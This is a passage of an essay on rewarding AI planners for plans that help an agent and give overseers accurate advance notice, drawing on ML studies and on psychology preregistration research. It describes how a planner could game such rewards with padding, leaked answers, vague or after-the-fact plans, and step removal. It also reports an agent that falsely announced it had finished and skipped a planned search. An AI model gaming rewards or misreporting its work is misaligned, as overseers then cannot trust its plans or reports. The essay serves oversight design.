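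Across three model families, the full reward outperformed the success-only reward by 2.0 to 2.6 points on programming and by 0.8 to 4.5 points on mathematics. Longer reasoning does not explain the gain, since near the end of training the planner given the full reward averaged 136 tokens of reasoning, compared with 166 for the planner rewarded only for success. In one published example, the decisive detail was a pair of symbols that made a text pattern match the whole input rather than any part of it.

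Three runs with the reasoning and three without still give a very rough estimate of uplift. For plan S, whose true uplift is 5 points, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 38 points. More runs reduce this error, but a model trained with five of each solved 53.2% of problems, compared with 54.9% for one trained with three. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging over more runs blurred useful differences between pieces of reasoning, but the result could also be due to chance.

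### Useful generic plans and useless additions

A plan can have uplift without being specific to its task. Liu and colleagues gave their agent the same standard plan for every bug. An overseer would learn nothing about a particular bug from that plan, yet it had uplift for all four models.

The other plan settings varied how much the plan required. Two rows of the table omit DeepSeek-R1 because it often failed to call its tools correctly when the plan changed, which makes its results hard to interpret.

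| Change to the standard plan | Demands on the agent | Effect on bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the reproduction phase | Fewer | Fewer fixed by all four models |
| Run existing tests at the start and end | More | Fewer fixed by DeepSeek-V3, slightly fewer by GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Add a summary of the changes at the end | More | Little change for the other three models |
| Repeat the plan every five steps | The same | More fixed by all four models |

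The summary phase adds content to the plan if agents seldom write a summary unprompted, but it adds almost no uplift, because the repair is finished by then. Repeating the plan adds no content but increases uplift, because the agent is less likely to lose track of the plan. A developer therefore can't use content to estimate uplift, or uplift to estimate content.

A poor plan can also be worse than none. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less often with the plan that omitted reproduction than with no plan, so they seem to have taken the omission as an instruction to skip that step. A planner that removed steps to raise its adherence score could therefore make the agent's work worse, and an uplift reward would discourage this.

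Measuring uplift on individual bugs is unreliable here too. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, each model gave the same result every time on only 287 to 401 of the 497 bugs. Across the four models, there were 96 cases in which a model fixed a bug without a plan but not with the standard plan. Only 31 remained when the researchers counted only bugs with consistent results.

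### What uplift leaves out

#### Plans that help but aren't followed

DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less closely than the other models, but it fixed far fewer bugs when the researchers removed the plan. They suggest that a plan can keep an agent's reasoning focused even when the agent follows it poorly. An uplift reward would give such a plan full credit, although an overseer who relied on the plan would be wrong about what the agent would do.

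One of EAGLET's published runs shows how this can happen. The task was to put a hot cup in a cabinet. Without a plan, GPT-4.1 heated a mug instead, put it in a cabinet and kept announcing that it had finished until it ran out of steps. Under EAGLET's plan, it was supposed to look for a cup on the countertops first and then in the sink. GPT-4.1 again took the mug from the countertop, heated it and put it away. It went to the sink only because the environment required another action, saw cups there and completed the task. Si and colleagues present the run as a success for the plan, but the agent had skipped the search of the sink that would have prevented its mistake.

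Liu and colleagues recommend using adherence as a signal during training and monitoring, but not as something to maximise, because an agent may have good reasons to adapt its plan. An overseer still needs to know when it does.

#### Plans that contain the answer

A plan can most reliably raise success by including the answer. If a plan for calculating 99² + 99 + 1 stated "9901", almost any executor would succeed, but the plan wouldn't explain the method. TraceLift's quality rubric for code penalises reasoning that includes the finished program. Its rubric for mathematics has no such rule, and the published reasoning for this problem reaches the answer, 9901. The planner had to solve the problem to write that, so it wasn't cheating, but the uplift then measures the planner's arithmetic more than its planning.

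The risk is greater when the planner has seen the correct answer. *Learning to Plan Before Answering* (Zhang, Sung and colleagues, 2025) describes LEPA, a method in which a model writes a plan, follows it to solve a problem, and revises the plan if the solution is wrong. The model may see the correct answer before each revision. If the revised plan leads to a correct solution, the plan and solution become training data. This selection would favour plans that leak the answer, so the model is instructed not to include the answer or any other details specific to the problem. LEPA does not separately check whether the plans leak the answer.

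After training, LEPA's model solved 30.2% of problems on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 28.2% for the best method without plans. The model doesn't see the answers during the test, so it must have learned something from its plans other than how to copy answers.

But the ban on specific details pushes the planner towards generic plans. In one example, the model had to simplify √(15 − 6√6) + √(15 + 6√6). The first plan was to analyse the problem carefully and look for useful theorems, and the model got it wrong. The revised plan was to simplify each root separately and pay attention to the signs, which led to the correct answer, 6. The second plan is more useful and rules out more, but it would still suit many other problems. In the date bug example, LEPA's rule would prevent the planner from mentioning `parse_date`, which is the detail an overseer would want to know.

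A narrower rule would forbid only the answer. The hint writer in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) sees the answer but is told to give only the key insight needed to reach it. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) also forbids hints that identify one option in a multiple-choice question without naming it. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), a second model rewrites each worked solution to stop before the final step, and a text search then looks for the answer. Most matches were harmless, such as an intermediate value that happened to equal the answer, so a filter that rejected every match would discard good plans.

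For software, the equivalent of the answer is the finished patch. A plan that contains the patch is not vacuous, because the overseer can see the exact change. But the planner has then done the work before anyone could object to the approach, and the overseer has to review code instead of a short plan.

#### Executors that need no plan

If an executor always fixes the date bug unaided, no plan can have positive uplift. Plans S and V both score zero, although an overseer with American customers would much prefer to read plan S. EAGLET's average gain fell from 19.9 points with the small Llama model to 3.6 with GPT-5, so uplift may become a less informative measure of plans as executors improve. A developer could measure uplift with a weaker executor, but a plan that helps a weak executor may not describe what a strong one will do.

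#### The cost of extra runs

Scoring one plan in EAGLET takes up to four runs, two with the plan and two without, so scoring eight plans for a task takes up to 32. Each run can take dozens of steps. Si and colleagues report that EAGLET took about 50 training steps, compared with 400 for a method that trains the executor directly. However, the stronger executor in EAGLET's reward was itself trained with that method, and the comparison leaves out those 400 steps.

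As in the baseline test, a developer can save runs by comparing every plan for a task with the same set of runs made without a plan, until training changes the executor.

### Combining uplift with advance notice

An overseer who wants to know in advance what the system will do needs a reward for accurate and informative plans, which uplift doesn't provide. The log-ratio reward does, but it also rewards pointless promises. Uplift can help filter out the ones that harm the work.

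Multiplying the two rewards, by analogy with TraceLift, would have bad side effects. An informative plan would earn nothing whenever the executor would have succeeded without it. If a plan had negative uplift, penalties for inaccurate forecasts would become rewards, so the planner would gain by misstating the probability that the executor will follow the plan.

A better combination would be

$$R = V + \mu\, g\, B,$$

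where *V* is the outcome, *B* is the log-ratio reward, and *g* is 0 if the plan clearly lowers the success rate and 1 otherwise. The developer would score *B* against the frozen plan and reject plans that give away the answer. Plan V would earn no bits, plan S would earn its bits even if the executor didn't need help, and the odd plan would lose its bits if it interfered with the repair.

The developer should estimate *g* from separate runs, because gating on the same run's success would distort the planner's forecast. Some distortion may remain if the planner can't predict whether the plan suits the program.

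The filter needs many runs. For the odd plan, it would take about 85 runs with the plan and 85 without it for the 15-point loss to reach twice its standard error. This is too many for every plan in training but manageable for a periodic check on a sample of plans. The filter would also miss odd promises that do no harm, so the overseer would still have to specify which questions the plan should answer.

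The success rate of the unplanned runs is the baseline for uplift, and the share of them that satisfies the plan is *q*, the baseline for the log-ratio reward. A developer who already measures uplift can therefore estimate *q* by having a judge compare the records of those runs with the plan, without running the executor again.

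## Does demanding detail before the work starts help?

A developer can also require detail without rewarding it. A system might refuse to start the executor until the plan names the function to change and the test to write, but give no extra credit for further detail. The planner would then gain nothing by adding arbitrary details, such as a promise to call the test `purple_heron`. It could still answer "the relevant function" and "a suitable test", so the requirement helps only if the answers are specific.

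Scientists have tried something similar with preregistration, in which they post their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a public, time-stamped document before they see the data. Analysing data involves many choices, such as which participants to exclude and which statistical test to run, and a researcher could keep trying combinations until one gives a significant result. Methodologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom, and exploiting them p-hacking. Preregistration prevents p-hacking only for the choices that the plan settles.

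### Forms that ask questions

Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, compared two formats on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a website that hosts such plans. The unstructured format gave researchers almost no guidance. The structured one asked 26 questions about the hypotheses, sample, variables and analysis. The team drew 53 plans at random from each format and later dropped one that its authors had withdrawn. Two coders independently scored each plan on 29 choices:

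- **0:** the plan does not restrict the choice.
- **1:** it restricts the choice to some extent.
- **2:** it leaves only one way to proceed.
- **3:** it also states that the researchers will do nothing else.

For example, a plan scores 1 if it mentions outliers (extreme data points) without defining them exactly, 2 if it defines them and states how the researchers will treat them, and 3 if it also states that the researchers will use only that method.

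The median score was 0.81 for structured plans and 0.57 for unstructured ones. A randomly chosen structured plan would outscore a randomly chosen unstructured one about three-quarters of the time. But even the best structured plan averaged only 1.47.

The form helped most where it asked a direct question. The average score for stating what would count as a significant result rose from 0.17 to 1.08, and the score for handling missing data rose from 0.19 to 0.76. The form did not ask which software or estimation method the researchers would use, and there the scores were 0.08 and 0.13. None of the 105 plans ruled out adding another main outcome later.

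The researchers chose their own format, so the structured format may not fully explain the better results. Those who used it were competing for $1,000 prizes, and staff had checked that they answered every question reasonably clearly. The coders could also see which format they were scoring. Bakker and colleagues doubt that less committed researchers preferred the loose format, since they could have skipped preregistration.

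Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, later found the same pattern in 300 studies. Plans written on more detailed templates usually gave more of the information needed to carry out the study.

People can supply much more detail when they know how it will be scored. In *Preregistration specificity and adherence*, Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues (2024) applied the same 0-to-3 scale to 53 plans for gambling research. The average was 0.97, or 0.83 excluding plans by members of the team. One plan scored 2.64 because two team members had written it specifically to score well. A planner trained against a published rubric would presumably also learn to add detail, though it might learn only to sound specific.

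### How vague plans escape

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked whether researchers followed their plans. They collected all 23 articles, with 38 plans in total, that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. To earn the badge, authors had to declare that a plan existed. They could also disclose any deviations, but the journal did not review the plans.

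The team excluded 11 plans. For four, they could not confidently identify which document was the final plan. The other seven lacked basic information, and six of those contained no statistical analysis. Their authors had still received the badge. Some software similarly gives a perfect score to an agent with no plan.

Of the 27 studies left, two followed their plans on all six points the team compared. One deviated and disclosed everything, and 24 had at least one deviation that they did not fully disclose. The analysis differed from the plan in 18 studies, and 13 of those did not disclose all the changes. Claesen and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of misconduct. Some changes came from journal reviewers, and some discrepancies were typing errors in the plan.

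Vague plans had an advantage in this comparison. The team recorded no deviation if an article was compatible with its plan, however little the plan specified. For example, one plan listed possible predictors for a statistical model but did not specify the model. The article reported a definite model, and the team counted this as following the plan. The team acknowledges that giving vague plans the benefit of the doubt made the assessment unfair in a sense.

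Articles or preprints were available for 20 of the 53 plans that Heirene and colleagues examined, and 13 of those 20 studies had at least one undeclared deviation. The coders separately recorded cases where they couldn't tell whether the researchers had followed the plan, which made up 211 of the 450 applicable judgements. In 190 of those, the plan lacked the necessary detail, and often the article did too. The adherence rate therefore varies widely depending on how a scorer treats the unclear cases.

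| Treatment of unclear cases | Judgements that count as following the plan |
|---|---|
| Give the benefit of the doubt | 90% |
| Leave them out | 81% |
| Count them as failures | 43% |

If a developer turned these rates into rewards, giving unclear cases the benefit of the doubt would reward the planner for being unclear. Leaving those cases out would let it write one easy, precise step and keep the rest vague. Only the last rule would reward the planner for being clear throughout. However, it would also penalize the planner when a case was unclear because of the record of the work, as happened in 21 of the 211 cases.

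Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of preregistration*, the plan for their own research on the subject, set out a rule that comes close to this. They divide a study into five essential parts, such as the data collection and the statistical model. Each part of the plan gets 0, 1 or 2 points for detail. If it gets at least 1, the coders check the article and award 1 point for consistency or 0 for inconsistency. The score is

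$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{5} d_k\, c_k,$$

where *d* is detail and *c* is consistency, so the maximum is 10. A part with no usable detail adds nothing, whatever the researchers did. In their example, a plan has detail scores of 1, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the study is consistent with the first two parts but not the third. The total is 3.

Plan V, the vague plan for the date bug, names no function, test or tool, so it would earn nothing under a rule like this even if the executor followed it perfectly. A plan that precisely described what the executor does by habit would still earn full marks, so the rule doesn't replace the baseline test.

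Clear wording doesn't guarantee that a prediction can fail, either. Heirene and colleagues describe a plan for studying sports bettors after the pandemic stopped live sport. One hypothesis was that some would turn to other forms of gambling, and another was that some would stop gambling. At least one had to be true, so together they resemble Popper's forecast that it will rain or not rain.

Unclear plans also take longer to score. Each coder usually spent about two and a half hours on a plan and its article, but two researchers spent six hours each on one unclear plan.

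### Were the more specific plans followed less?

Researchers might break detailed plans more often because such plans give them more ways to deviate. Most of these studies cannot test that. Bakker and colleagues did not compare plans with articles, and Claesen and colleagues did not grade the plans' level of detail. Heirene and colleagues scored both detail and adherence but did not test whether they were related.

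Their results do show why a simple count of deviations would mislead. Hypotheses were among the best-described parts of the gambling plans, averaging above 2 out of 3, and 7 of the 20 studies had an undeclared deviation in their hypotheses. Descriptions of how outliers would be handled averaged 0.38, and no study had an undeclared deviation there, but the coders could judge adherence on outliers in only two of the 20 studies. Researchers may have departed from their intentions about outliers as often as they changed their hypotheses, without the coders being able to detect it.

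The 300 psychology studies give better evidence, because the protocol checks consistency only where a plan has usable detail. Van den Akker and colleagues found that researchers described their variables in more usable detail than other parts of the study, and also followed those descriptions more consistently. IOPS's *Olmo van den Akker*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, reports that statistical models were poorly specified and inconsistently followed. So researchers tended to adhere more closely to the parts of a study they had planned in more detail.

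This doesn't prove that writing more detail makes people keep their promises, because knowing more in advance could make a plan both more detailed and easier to keep. Researchers often know which questionnaire they will use before they start, but they may learn from the data that their planned analysis is unsuitable. Likewise, a planner that reads the code before it commits to a plan should find it easier both to add detail and to follow the plan.

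### Does a plan change the work?

Even a detailed plan may have little effect if nobody checks it. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that had no preregistration. If preregistration prevented p-hacking, the preregistered studies should have had fewer significant results and smaller effects. The paper found no association with either. Preregistered studies did have larger samples, averaging 960 participants compared with 537. Researchers chose whether to preregister their studies, so other differences between the two groups could have masked an effect.

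Stronger results come from registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data. *Preregistration in practice* describes a comparison in which 44% of the results in registered reports were positive, against 96% in ordinary publications. Part of that gap may arise because researchers use the format for riskier hypotheses. Journals also promise to publish an accepted study whatever it finds, so researchers have less reason to bend the analysis towards a positive result. The comparison can't separate the effect of this change in incentives from the effect of checking for vague plans.

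A developer could copy both features by having someone approve the agent's plan before the run and giving the planner no reward for how well the run matches it. A mismatch would still trigger a review.

### A form for an agent's plan

The preregistration studies suggest asking a separate question about each choice that matters to the overseer. For the date bug, the form might look like this:

| Field | Empty answer | Checkable answer | Evidence |
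|---|---|---|---|
| Code to change | The relevant files | `parse_date` only | List of edits |
| New test | A suitable test | 29/02/2028 becomes 29 February | Test results before and after the fix |
| Tools | Whatever is necessary | File editor and test runner | Log of tool calls |
| Stopping condition | When it works | When the full suite passes, or after three failed fixes | Test results and log |
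| What the agent will not do | Anything harmful | Edit existing tests or change the date display | List of edits |

Ordinary code can check most of these answers, so the developer depends less on an LLM judge that might accept stock phrases. The form also has no field for the name of the test or the number of blank lines, so a plan can include few pointless promises.

Bakker and colleagues recommend that researchers state explicitly what they will not do, because omissions are ambiguous. If a plan never mentions outliers, the researchers may intend to keep them all or to decide later. Heirene and colleagues are less sure that such statements add much, and suggest treating scores of 2 and 3 as equivalent until someone tests whether the statements help. The case seems stronger for agents, since a program can search the list of edits for a forbidden file. The planner could still fill the field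 with actions that no run would take, such as deleting a month of the year, so the overseer should choose at least some of the prohibitions.

Heirene and colleagues also advise researchers to state what result would prove their hypothesis wrong. For each answer, a planner could similarly name an action that would contradict it. If the answer is "`parse_date` only", the action might be editing a helper function. If the planner can't name a plausible action, the answer probably rules nothing out.

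A compulsory field can produce false precision. One researcher told Claesen and colleagues that fixing the sample size of an observational study in advance had not been realistic. A planner that has not yet seen the code is in a similar position. The form should therefore also accept "unknown" together with a conservative first step that a program can also check, such as listing every function that reads dates before editing any file.

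The form also needs to state which routine actions the plan can leave out. Several researchers told Claesen and colleagues that they had not mentioned removing duplicate internet addresses because they considered it standard practice. Similarly, an agent might open forty files to find one function, and a scorer that treated each file as a deviation would send the overseer many false alarms. The form should ask for information instead of prescribing extra phases of work, because extra phases can reduce an agent's success.

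### Revising a plan without rewriting it to fit

Researchers often have good reasons to change a plan, so some publish a record of the changes. In one study that Claesen and colleagues examined, the researchers had planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and reported both numbers. Heirene and colleagues kept a log of changes to their own preregistered study. They had planned to search for plans at most twice, but searched a third time because they had found only 49 of the 53 they wanted. They also replaced one-sided statistical tests with two-sided ones after seeing that the differences went in both directions. They warned that this might have increased the risk of false positives, which let readers take that risk into account.

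The record of a plan and its revisions has to be orderly. Claesen and colleagues couldn't assess two studies from one article because the plan existed in several versions with partial updates. An agent system can easily avoid this by saving the frozen plan and logging each later revision with the time, the reason and the observation that prompted it.

The times matter because they separate replanning from rewriting. Suppose plan S is the frozen plan. The executor writes the February test but finds the fault in a helper function rather than in `parse_date`, so it changes the helper and runs the full suite. The planner revises the second step to match, either before or after the edit.

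| When the planner revises | Score against the frozen plan | Score against the final plan | Score against the plan in force at each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| After the edit | 2/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |

The frozen score measures how much of the approved plan survived. The last column shows whether the executor kept its current commitments, and it is the only one that distinguishes the two cases. A planner could still get a perfect score in that column by announcing each action just before the executor takes it. The developer should therefore use that score to monitor the system and base any reward for advance notice on the frozen plan alone.

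But a reward based on the frozen plan can discourage honest revision. Under the log-ratio reward, keeping plan S earns 3.75 bits more than breaking it. If each bit is worth 0.1 and success is worth 1, a system that receives both rewards earns more on average by sticking with a failing plan, unless revising it raises the chance of success by more than 37 percentage points. At 0.02 per bit, the threshold is 7.5 points.

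The planner can reduce this problem by including the likely revision in the original plan: "If the fault is outside `parse_date`, name the function responsible before editing it." An executor that follows this branch is still following the plan. Unlike "or adjust as needed", the branch depends on a finding that the overseer can check, and it still requires the executor to do something when the condition arises. The scorer should include the branch when it measures the plan's content.

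The overseer doesn't have to approve every revision. The system could log a change in the choice of test and let the executor continue, but pause it if the planner's revision involves editing a file that the frozen plan had put off limits, so that someone can read the reason before the file is changed.
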